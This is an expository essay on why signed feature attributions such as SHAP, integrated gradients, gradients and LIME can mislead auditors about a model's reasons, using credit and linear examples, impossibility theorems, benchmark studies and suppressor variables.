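# Why signed feature attributions can mislead overseers about a model's reasons

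## What a signed attribution says and what overseers read into it

A feature attribution is a set of scores that divides one output of a predictive model among the model's inputs. In a signed attribution, each score is positive or negative, and people usually take a positive score to mean that the input pushed the output up and a negative score to mean that it pushed the output down. The scores matter most to overseers, the people or systems that judge a model's behaviour and act on that judgement, such as auditors, regulators or safety researchers. Overseers want to know the model's reasons, and they can easily read signed scores as a list of those reasons.

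Take a bank whose model estimates each loan applicant's chance of repaying. The bank turns one applicant down. An auditor opens the file and finds the score −0.3 beside the entry "married". The case is invented, but its ingredients are ordinary: *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), which turns attributions into written narratives, presents a refused applicant whose file reads "male: married". The auditor could take the minus sign in four ways:

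- As a contribution: compared with some baseline, being married accounts for part of a lower output in this applicant's case.
- As a local effect: if someone changed "married" to "single" in the file and left every other entry alone, the model's output would rise.
- As an association in the data: married borrowers in the bank's records repaid less often than the rest, ignoring everything else about them.
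- As an effect in the world: marriage itself makes this person less likely to repay.

The auditor would act differently on each of the four. A negative local effect means that the bank marks people down for being married, which an auditor concerned with discrimination would want to stop. A negative association is a fact about past borrowers, which the model may or may not use. The four can also differ in sign. For example, married borrowers might repay more often than single ones, yet the model might subtract points for marriage after accounting for household income. Even the contribution and the local effect can have opposite signs if the model weights marriage differently for different applicants.

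The wording that accompanies attributions often blurs these readings. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) includes a credit scenario whose text tells the applicant that a variable with a green bar "increases the chances of approval" and that a red bar means the opposite. The bars show contributions, but the text describes an effect, so an applicant could reasonably try to change the variable. The meaning of a sign also depends on the convention used. In a prompt from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), positive SHAP values (SHAP is defined below) push toward the adverse outcome and negative ones toward the favourable outcome. Under that convention, the auditor's −0.3 would have counted in the applicant's favour.

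### Models, features and baselines

We treat a model as a function $f$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a single number, and we call each entry $x_i$ a feature. If the model chooses among several classes, the number is its score for one of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field in this notation.

The simplest case is the linear regression model, $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. The coefficient $w_i$ is the change in the output when $x_i$ rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. So the coefficient is the local effect per unit, and it is the same for every applicant.

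The analyst measures a contribution against a baseline $x'$, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with a case where the suspected cause was absent. For image networks, they suggest a black image. A loan file has no equally obvious baseline. An analyst might use zeros, the average applicant, a sample of past applicants or someone the bank approved, and this choice can determine whether the contribution is positive or negative.

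One example in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) scores default risk against a reference applicant who borrows 20,000. A loan of 30,000 receives +0.45 in one case, and a loan of 10,000 receives −0.38 in another. Both scores fit the ordinary belief that larger loans are riskier, but an overseer who saw only the −0.38 might conclude that loan size lowers risk.

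Many methods guarantee that the scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. This guarantee is easy to trust too much. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, for scores measured against a passing applicant, that exact addition shows that the scores account for the chosen comparison, but not that the comparison was sensible.

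### Five ways to compute a score

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one feature:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A positive gradient means that a small increase in the feature, with everything else fixed, would raise the output.

Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the reason for multiplying the gradient by the input with two investments, whose total capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show where an extra unit of money would grow fastest, but working out how much of the final capital came from each investment also requires knowing how much was put in. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and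 colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Under this linear estimate, a positive score means that the output is higher than it would be with the feature at zero.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, adapts a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. Imagine revealing the applicant's file one entry at a time and noting how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what is already known, so SHAP averages over every order of revealing:

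$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the chance that exactly those features come before feature $i$ in a random order. A positive SHAP score means revealing the feature's value raises the expected output, on average over the orders.

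The definition doesn't specify how to fill in the entries that are still hidden. An analyst can draw them from the reference distribution regardless of the known values (the interventional version) or from cases that share those values (the conditional version). Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent, and features in a loan file seldom are.

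Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A positive score means that the feature's movement from its baseline value to its present value raised the output, in total, along that line.

LIME works from samples. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the procedure perturbs the input many times, records the model's output for each perturbed version $z$, gives more weight to versions close to the original, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

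$$\underset{g}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close the perturbed version $z$ is to the original input $x$, $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises the complexity of $g$. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the attribution. A positive coefficient means that the fitted output rises with the simplified feature among the nearby samples. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a patient's sneeze and headache count towards a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" counts against it.

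For tables of numbers, LIME by default simplifies each numerical feature by cutting it into bins, usually four, so that "income" becomes "income lies in the same bin as this applicant's". The sign then depends on how that bin compares with the other bins.

### One linear model through all five

Let $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$, and suppose an applicant has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. Across all applicants, $x_1$ averages 3 and $x_2$ averages 1, and the two features are independent. The output is 0 for this applicant and 5 for the average one.

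The gradient is +2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$ at every input. Multiplying by the input gives +2 and −2. SHAP starts from the average applicant's output of 5. Revealing $x_1$ lowers the expected output to 1, a step of −4, and then revealing $x_2$ lowers it to 0, a step of −1. The opposite order gives each feature the same step, because the model is linear and the features are independent, so the SHAP scores are −4 and −1. Integrated gradients matches gradient times input if the baseline is zero, and matches SHAP if the baseline is the average applicant.

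Without bins, LIME recovers the coefficients, apart from any shrinkage that the complexity penalty causes. With bins, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that, for a linear model and a large sample, the score is the coefficient times the difference between the mean of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins' means, with the latter subtracted from the former. Suppose the four bins have means 1, 2, 4 and 5 for $x_1$, and 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 for $x_2$. The applicant is in the lowest bin of $x_1$ and the highest of $x_2$, so the scores are about −5.3 and −1.3.

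| Method | Compared with | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a slightly different value | +2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | zero | +2 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | +2 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | the average applicant | −4 | −1 |
| SHAP | the average applicant | −4 | −1 |
| LIME, no bins | nearby values | +2 | −1 |
| LIME, four bins | the other bins | −5.3 | −1.3 |

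Every row has a minus sign for $x_2$, but the sign for $x_1$ differs between rows. Both signs for $x_1$ are correct for this model and this applicant. Raising $x_1$ by one unit always raises the output by 2, but this applicant's $x_1$ is two units below average, which lowers the output by 4.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) similarly separates methods for neural networks that measure sensitivity from those that measure an effect relative to zero, a chosen reference or the average prediction. It attributes most of the disagreement among methods to their different baselines.

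The methods compute every score in the table from the model and, in some rows, the spread of the inputs. They don't use data on whether borrowers repaid, so the scores alone cannot show that a feature is associated with repayment in the data, let alone that it affects repayment.

### What counts as a sign error

An attribution has a sign error when its sign is opposite to that of the quantity the reader takes it to report. The −4 beside $x_1$ is correct as a contribution relative to the average applicant, but it is a sign error if an overseer reads it as the local effect. Whether an attribution is wrong therefore depends on which quantity it is taken to report. Sarpong and Commey list a misreading from published applied work, that one more unit of a feature would change the prediction by the amount of its score. In the table, however, one more unit of $x_1$ changes the output by +2, regardless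 of its SHAP score.

Sign errors have different causes and need different remedies. Sometimes the attribution method itself gets the sign of a feature's contribution wrong. Suppose a model has one feature, $x$, and outputs $x(3 - x)$. The output is 2 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$, so the feature's contribution relative to zero is +2. Gradient times input gives −2 because the slope at $x = 2$ is negative. Interpreting that score differently can't make it a correct estimate of the contribution.

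In other cases the method describes the model correctly, but the model does not match the world. Garreau and von Luxburg retell the example of a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, probably because hospitals treated those patients fastest. A negative score for asthma would accurately reflect the model but have the wrong sign for asthma's effect on a patient. An overseer would need to see that score before anyone used the model to decide who can wait, so a better attribution method would not solve the problem.

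The remaining failure is misreading the attribution. *Tell Me a Story!* includes a narrative stating that the refused applicant had duly paid off existing credits, and then that the negative SHAP value for credit history suggests "some risk associated with this factor". The value shows only that this history lowered the output relative to the baseline, which could happen merely because other applicants' histories scored even better.

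These failures are hard to tell apart from the outside. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so they argued for their own method from axioms. Sarpong and Commey are more forgiving and trace each failure in their survey to someone using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. That explanation fits the split over $x_1$ well, but it is less convincing for the $x(3-x)$ model, where the score is supposed to approximate the answer to the question being asked.

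Analysts read the signs of regression coefficients as causes long before there were neural networks to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradient the natural analogue of a coefficient, so three classic problems with interpreting coefficients carry over. Collinearity, a strong correlation among inputs, leaves their separate coefficients poorly determined, and a sign can flip when the model is refitted on new data. A suppressor variable improves prediction mainly by removing noise from another input, and it can have a sizeable coefficient even though, in the classical case, it has no relation to the outcome. In a Simpson reversal, a relation has one sign in every subgroup and the opposite sign in the pooled data, so the coefficient's sign can depend on whether the model includes the grouping.

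## Why a positive contribution need not mean a positive effect

The sign of an attribution can mislead an overseer even when the features are independent, the model is linear and the attribution method works perfectly. A careful reader can still work out a feature's local effect from its contribution in a linear model, but in a nonlinear model the two can differ so much that the contribution gives no reliable information about the local effect.

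### Below the mean, the sign flips

For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's mean in the reference data. Revealing $x_i$ replaces its average value with its actual value, and in a linear model that step has the same size in every order. (The formula holds for interventional SHAP in general, and for conditional SHAP when the features are independent.)

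Suppose the bank's model adds 0.02 to an applicant's output for every thousand of income, and the average applicant earns 45 thousand. An applicant who earns 30 thousand has an income attribution of $0.02 \times (30 - 45) = -0.3$. An auditor who took this for a local effect would conclude that the model lowers an applicant's output for earning more, when every extra thousand raises it.

The sign of the SHAP score matches the sign of the coefficient exactly as often as the feature lies above its mean. If the feature's distribution is symmetric, that is half the time, so an overseer who reads SHAP signs as local effects does no better than chance, however strong the effect is and however accurate the model. For a skewed feature such as income, where most people earn less than the mean, the rate falls below half. For a yes/no feature coded as 1 and 0, only people with a "yes" lie above the mean,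 so the rate of agreement is the share of people with a "yes". If 70% of applicants are married, the sign for "married" matches the coefficient 70% of the time. A high rate of agreement for such a feature is therefore no evidence that the method has found the direction of the feature's effect.

Integrated gradients behaves the same way, except that the analyst picks the reference value, called the baseline. On a linear model the score is $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so with a positive coefficient the score is positive if the baseline is below the applicant's value and negative if it is above. For the applicant who earns 30 thousand, income scores +0.6 against a baseline of zero, −0.3 against the average applicant and +0.1 against an approved applicant who earns 25 thousand.

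Koenen and Wright show the shift in a trained network. They generated data from

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and trained a network on 2,000 cases. The feature $X_2$ follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and each extra unit of it raises the outcome by one unit. The plain gradient for $X_2$ was close to 1 throughout. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline should give scores centred on 2, and moving the baseline to the feature means should centre them on zero. For a network that had learned the function exactly, about 98% of the scores for $X_2$ would be positive with the first baseline and 50% with the second. Koenen and Wright treat both sets as valid: the first gives the feature's own contribution, and the second gives its contribution relative to that of an average value.

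A reader who knows the baseline can undo this by dividing the score by $x_i - x'_i$, which leaves the coefficient, but that repair depends on the model being linear. For example, $f(x) = 0.8x^2 - x$ has a slope of +0.6 and an output of −0.2 at the input $x = 1$. The contribution is +0.088 against a baseline of 0.8, where the output is −0.288, but −0.2 against a baseline of 0, where the output is 0. Both baselines lie below the input, so dividing by the distance changes neither sign. The output decreases as $x$ rises from 0 to about 0.6 and then increases, and the comparison with 0 includes the decrease.

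### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved how badly a feature's score can mislead someone who wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Their result applies to every attribution method with two particular properties.

The first property is completeness, the exact addition described earlier, here with the output averaged over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

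$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

The second is linearity, in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of the features, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ must get the score it would have got if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, given mild smoothness conditions for integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey list completeness and linearity among the axioms that integrated gradients satisfies, and people often cite such axioms as reasons to trust a method. Here they are what makes the proof work. For a model without interactions, the two properties together leave only one possible score:

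$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j)$$

This score depends on the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline, not on its slope at the input.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within some interval around its present value, and the baseline must put some probability outside the part of that interval that counts as "near". If the baseline is the training data, a single training case there is enough. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any specified way near the input and are piecewise linear farther away. Neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, meet this condition once they are moderately large. Linear models don't, which is why the repair above works for them.

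Now suppose an overseer uses any rule at all to decide, from the attribution, between two hypotheses such as "rising" and "falling". The rule's specificity is its chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which the first hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is its chance of correctly rejecting the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

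$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Rejecting the first hypothesis at random with probability $\tau$, without examining the model, gives specificity $1-\tau$ and sensitivity $\tau$. So no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better performance than this random guessing.

The proof changes the model far from the input. Each model below has one feature, and its output follows straight lines between the points shown. The input is 5, the baseline is fixed at 0, and "near" means between 4 and 6.

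| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Slope at 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Models A and B do opposite things near the input but get the same score, because completeness fixes the score as the output at 5 minus the output at 0. Any rule based on the score must therefore treat them alike. If the rule rejects "rising" with probability $r$ when the score is +1, its specificity is at most $1-r$ because of model A, and its sensitivity is at most $r$ because of model B. Specificity and sensitivity therefore add up to at most 1, as the theorem states. Models A and C are identical near the input but get opposite scores. For the general case, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input, attach a straight line outside that region and solve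 for the slope that gives the score they want.

Any summary of a complicated function loses information, so some pairs of models will share a score. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that such a pair can differ in exactly the respect the overseer wants to test. That seems right, and it also means that interpreting the score more cleverly won't help. The overseer's rule may use the input and the baseline as well as the score, so the theorem covers dividing the score by the distance from the baseline.

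The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not establish how often models change direction between the baseline and the input, as models B and C do. A credit model trained on real borrowers might rarely do that. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training could produce models with enough extra structure for attributions to be informative. They also show that the plain gradient avoids the problem because it does not use the baseline. For a small enough neighbourhood, it perfectly separates models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are not. Their proof covers interventional SHAP, and they expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to later work.

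A more recent theorem with a similar name, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), is about rankings of features. It shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, because equally good models can rank the same features differently. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't require collinearity and applies to a single fixed model.

### How often the signs disagree for ordinary curves

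Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average case, where the model is drawn at random rather than chosen as a counterexample. They take models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x = 1$. According to their proposition, if the baseline average $\mathbb{E}X^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope with probability between 25% and 50%.

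With $n = 2$, the slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a > 0.5$. By completeness, the score is

$$f(1) - \mathbb{E}f(X) = a\,(1 - \mathbb{E}X^2) - (1 - \mathbb{E}X).$$

Suppose the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal chance. Then $\mathbb{E}X = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}X^2 = 0.64$, so the score is $0.36a - 1$, which is positive only when $a > 2.78$. When $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, the output rises with the feature but the score is negative. A standard normal variable falls in that range about 31% of the time, as the proposition predicts.

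The prediction fails, however, if the baseline is always 0.8. The stated condition holds because $\mathbb{E}X^2$ is still 0.64. But $\mathbb{E}X$ is now 0.8, so the score is $0.36a - 0.2$, and the signs disagree only when $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.56. That happens about 2% of the time, far below the published minimum of 25%.

The discrepancy comes from a step in the appendix, where the proof replaces $a(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n) - (1 - \mathbb{E}X)$ with $a(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n) - 1$. This is correct only if the baseline has mean zero, which the proposition doesn't assume. Adding that assumption repairs the proof, and assuming a negative mean would also work. The main theorem doesn't depend on this step.

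The same calculation for a few baselines shows what drives the disagreement:

| Baseline | Score is positive when | Chance that the signs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| always 0.8 | $a > 0.56$ | 2% |
| always 0 | $a > 1$ | 15% |
| 0.8 or −0.8, equal chance | $a > 2.78$ | 31% |
| always −0.8 | $a > 5$ | 31% |

With a fixed baseline, the contribution's sign differs from the slope's more often the farther the baseline is from the input. A contribution measured against a nearby baseline is nearly the slope times a short distance, so it usually has the slope's sign. When the baseline is distant, the contribution also depends on how the curve changes between the baseline and the input.

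The missing condition is also common in practice. Analysts often standardise each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 before training, and SHAP then uses the standardised data as its baseline. In the example, this gives $\mathbb{E}X = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}X^2 = 1$, which is at the edge of the proposition's range. The score at $x = 1$ is then −1 for every value of $a$, and it has the wrong sign for the local effect about 31% of the time.

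### What the experiments on trained networks measured

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like the models in the proof by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, with a different random seed each time. Five datasets were tables covering wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone ages. The other three were standard sets of small images. Average accuracy on the seven classification tasks ranged from 80% to 100%.

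For each network, they took 20 test examples and moved one feature at a time, up and down, by at most a tenth of its range. On the image datasets, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten of them. They recorded whether the output was higher on average after the upward moves or after the downward ones. This is the question behind algorithmic recourse, the task of telling someone what to change to get a better decision. They then tested 40 thresholds, predicting "higher after upward moves" whenever the feature's score exceeded the threshold.

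SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, all the methods were close to random.

These results are weaker evidence against SHAP than they look, because the recourse test compares SHAP's raw score with a threshold, a method that fails even on a linear model. Suppose a network were perfectly linear, its features were symmetric around their means, and its positive and negative coefficients were equally large. The scores $\beta_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ would then have the same distribution for features with positive coefficients as for features with negative ones. At every threshold, the test would produce as many false alarms as correct detections, as random guessing would. Yet dividing each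 score by the feature's deviation from its mean would recover every coefficient exactly.

Bilodeau and colleagues remark that all the methods recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly. This is true of the information in the scores, but not of the test they ran. So part of SHAP's poor performance in the tables probably comes from how the test reads the scores, and the experiments don't show how large that part is. Repeating them with divided scores would help. In defence of the test, Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses SHAP or integrated gradients in this way to decide which features to adjust for in the interest of fairness. The test matters for oversight if overseers also read raw signs as directions.

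The reading can't explain all the results, though. Bilodeau and colleagues tried integrated gradients with two baselines. One set every feature to zero, which is the mean in the rescaled tables, and the other set every feature to its minimum. No feature can lie below its minimum, so on a linear model the second baseline never gives a score of the wrong sign. It generally did better than the zero baseline, as the linear formula predicts, but it was still often close to random, probably because of curvature and interactions. A second test ignored signs and used only the size of a score to detect whether the output was sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients also did badly on that test, although in a linear model larger coefficients tend to produce larger scores.

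Bilodeau and colleagues give a similar warning about scores near zero. They cite a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how patients' survival compares between treatments. In general, that inference is invalid. For example, a feature at its mean in a linear model gets a score of zero however large its coefficient is.

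### From the model's direction to the data's

Many researchers want to use the sign to learn about customers or patients, which requires a further inference, from the model to the world, that can also be wrong. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found this practice widespread in business research and then studied the inference. They used simulated data because checking the sign against an effect requires knowing the effect's true direction.

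Raw SHAP signs would be a poor test of whether a model has learned the true direction of each effect. Even if a linear model had learned every effect correctly, the signs would match the true directions only about 50% of the time for symmetrically distributed features. Dividing each score by $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ first would make the comparison fairer.

Even the divided score gives only the direction of a feature's effect in the model, which may differ from its direction in the world. Suppose the true effect is positive but the model's coefficient is negative. The raw score is then positive whenever the feature lies below its mean, so it matches the true sign by coincidence. The divided score always has the coefficient's sign, so it never matches. Dividing can therefore lower the measured agreement with the world while describing the model better.

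Wang and colleagues avoid the problem with raw signs by looking at changes. They move a feature by a small amount $\delta$, recompute its SHAP score, and check whether the score moved in the same direction as the true outcome:

$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\phi_j(x_j+\delta) - \phi_j(x_j)\bigr) = \operatorname{sign}\bigl(G(x_j+\delta) - G(x_j)\bigr)$$

Here $G$ is the function that generated the data, and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model the mean cancels and the left side becomes the sign of $\beta_j\delta$. For LIME, they multiply the coefficient by $\delta$, because the coefficient already estimates a slope. Where the true change is negligible, they count the explanation as correct only if it also barely changes.

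They applied this measure to 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, the strength of the correlations among them, the curved terms and the interactions. For each dataset, they searched several families of models and kept the one that predicted best. The directions were often right on average, but the results varied widely between datasets, with a long tail of bad cases even among models that predicted well. Correlation among the features worsened the results most, while curvature and interactions had limited practical effect.

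That last finding may seem to clash with Bilodeau and colleagues, for whom curvature is the whole problem. I think the two fit together, because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues compare SHAP scores at two nearby values of the same feature, so most of what happens far away drops out of the difference. In a model without interactions all of it drops out:

$$\phi_j(x_j+\delta) - \phi_j(x_j) = f_j(x_j+\delta) - f_j(x_j)$$

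Comparing SHAP scores from two neighbouring inputs can therefore show the direction of a feature's effect, which a single score cannot. But an overseer who can recompute SHAP at a changed input could just as well look at how the model's output changes.

Choosing a more specific baseline can also make signs match expectations more often. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) applies this to house prices by comparing one house with another particular house. The study checks whether normalised scores have the expected sign: positive for floor area and building grade, negative for traffic noise. The pairwise methods had the highest share of expected signs for all three features. The check somewhat favours these methods because it also requires a score of zero when the two houses have the same value for a feature, which a pairwise comparison gives automatically. It also relies on assumptions about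 the housing market, so a surprising sign could come from the model or the market as easily as from the method.

Some features have no single direction. If an output rises both when a feature moves above its average and when it moves below, the feature can have large SHAP scores while its overall slope is near zero. *φ-Table* (2025) addresses this by listing each feature's SHAP importance next to a regression coefficient that summarises its direction, with an interval and a measure of how stable the coefficient is under resampling. In synthetic and real data, some of the highest-ranked features had weak or unstable coefficients. The table marks these as ambiguous, which seems better than assigning them a positive or negative sign.

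### Benchmarks where the correct sign is known

The evidence looks quite different when these methods are tested on contributions, the quantity they are supposed to estimate. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built a benchmark in which they knew every contribution and its sign in advance. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points and realistic correlations between places. The outcome was a sum of functions, one for each point, and each function was made of straight pieces with different slopes and passed through zero. Against a baseline of zero, the true contribution of a point is therefore the value of its function.

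They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps, and it explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in the outcome on the rest. A linear regression explained only 65%, so the problem was far from linear. Scores from integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion (which sets one input to zero and records the change in the output) had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. For the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the average correlation was almost zero. In one map, the gradient was negative over the eastern tropical Pacific and positive over the tropical Atlantic, while the true contributions had the opposite signs.

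So the ranking of the methods is nearly the reverse of Bilodeau and colleagues' ranking on the tables, where gradients often beat integrated gradients in a test of local effects. Gradients are useless here because this is a test of contributions. A claim that one attribution method is more faithful than another means little unless we know whether it refers to local effects or contributions.

A correlation of 0.8 still allows sign errors. If the scores and the true contributions followed a joint normal distribution with means of zero, their signs would agree about 80% of the time, and most of the errors would be among small contributions. This is only a rough guide, since real maps may not follow that distribution. The benchmark also favors the methods, because its function has no interactions and its true baseline is the one that the successful methods use.

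Mamalakis and colleagues also found that a common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation gets signs wrong because of how it computes scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. This variant counts only the positive terms at each step, so every input's score is either zero or has the same sign as the prediction. For a map with a positive prediction, it gave positive scores to the entire Atlantic, where the true contributions were negative. These signs are wrong even for a reader who wants contributions and knows the baseline. Another variant, which keeps both positive and negative terms, matched the true contributions about as well as integrated gradients did.

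One weakness of this kind of benchmark is that a network may predict the outcome without using the function that generated it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on artificial images by using objects at the edge and ignoring central objects that were also meant to matter. In the climate benchmark, neighbouring temperatures move together, so a network could similarly shift weight from one grid point to the next without predicting much worse. Part of the gap between 0.8 and a perfect correlation may therefore come from the network rather than the attribution methods.

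Zhang and colleagues removed this doubt by setting the weights of their networks by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and reports the most common colour. Pixels of the winning colour contribute positively to its probability, and pixels of the competing colours contribute negatively, so the correct sign of every relevant pixel is known. They scored each method by how well its positive and negative areas matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a pass mark of 0.5.

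DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, passed the test when the signs were ignored. It failed when scored on the positive pixels alone or the negative pixels alone. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour. An overseer could trust such a map to show which pixels affect the network's output and still learn little about whether those pixels raise or lower it.

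The result for integrated gradients mostly reflects the choice of baseline. The method failed the test with a black baseline, the usual default for images, but passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. Most people would not notice the difference between the two shades. The designers of an artificial network know the right background, but an auditor of a trained network usually doesn't.

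These benchmarks used small networks of older kinds, and Zhang and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture behind language models. A more recent study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), applies SHAP to features learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study compares the scores with measured causal effects, and tests separately whether they find the features that matter most and whether they get the direction of each effect right.

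Scores computed for individual inputs seemed better than global scores at finding important features, but that advantage disappeared once the study controlled for how active the features were, and in one part of the network it reversed. Under the same controls, the scores for individual inputs were still better at identifying the direction of a feature's effect. This result is more favorable to signs than most of those above, but scores can be more accurate than global ones and still have a high error rate.

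The study also inserted sentiment into texts or deleted it, and tested whether the scores could identify the features responsible. For insertions the result was 0.792, well above the chance level of 0.5. For deletions it was only 0.520 and 0.509, although a separate readout detected the deletion correctly in 77% of the pairs. The study attributes the weaker result to deletions spreading their effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. If so, an overseer who looks for the feature behind a missing influence may find only scores near zero, even when the features together have changed the output.

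## Suppressor variables and the signs they receive

When features are independent, a well-fitted linear model gives each one a coefficient with the same sign as its association with the outcome. When features are correlated, the signs can differ, and suppressor variables are the classic case. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which the prevalence of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. If normal blood pressure rises with age, a high reading is more worrying in a 30-year-old than in a 75-year-old, so a model predicts better if it subtracts the part of the reading that age explains. Age therefore gets a negative weight, although old and young patients are equally likely to have the disease.

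### Two correlated predictors

Two predictors are enough to show where the sign comes from. Standardise two features and an outcome so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Let $r_{1y}$ and $r_{2y}$ be the features' correlations with the outcome, and $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other. The least-squares coefficients then satisfy

$$\beta_1 + r_{12}\beta_2 = r_{1y}, \qquad r_{12}\beta_1 + \beta_2 = r_{2y}.$$

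In each equation, a feature's correlation with the outcome is its own coefficient plus what it picks up through the other feature. Solving the first equation for $\beta_1$ and substituting it into the second gives

$$\beta_2 = \frac{r_{2y} - r_{12}\,r_{1y}}{1 - r_{12}^2}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the coefficient has the same sign as the numerator. The product $r_{12}r_{1y}$ is the correlation feature 2 would have with the outcome if it added no information beyond feature 1. If feature 2's actual correlation with the outcome is lower than this product, its coefficient is negative, even when that correlation is positive.

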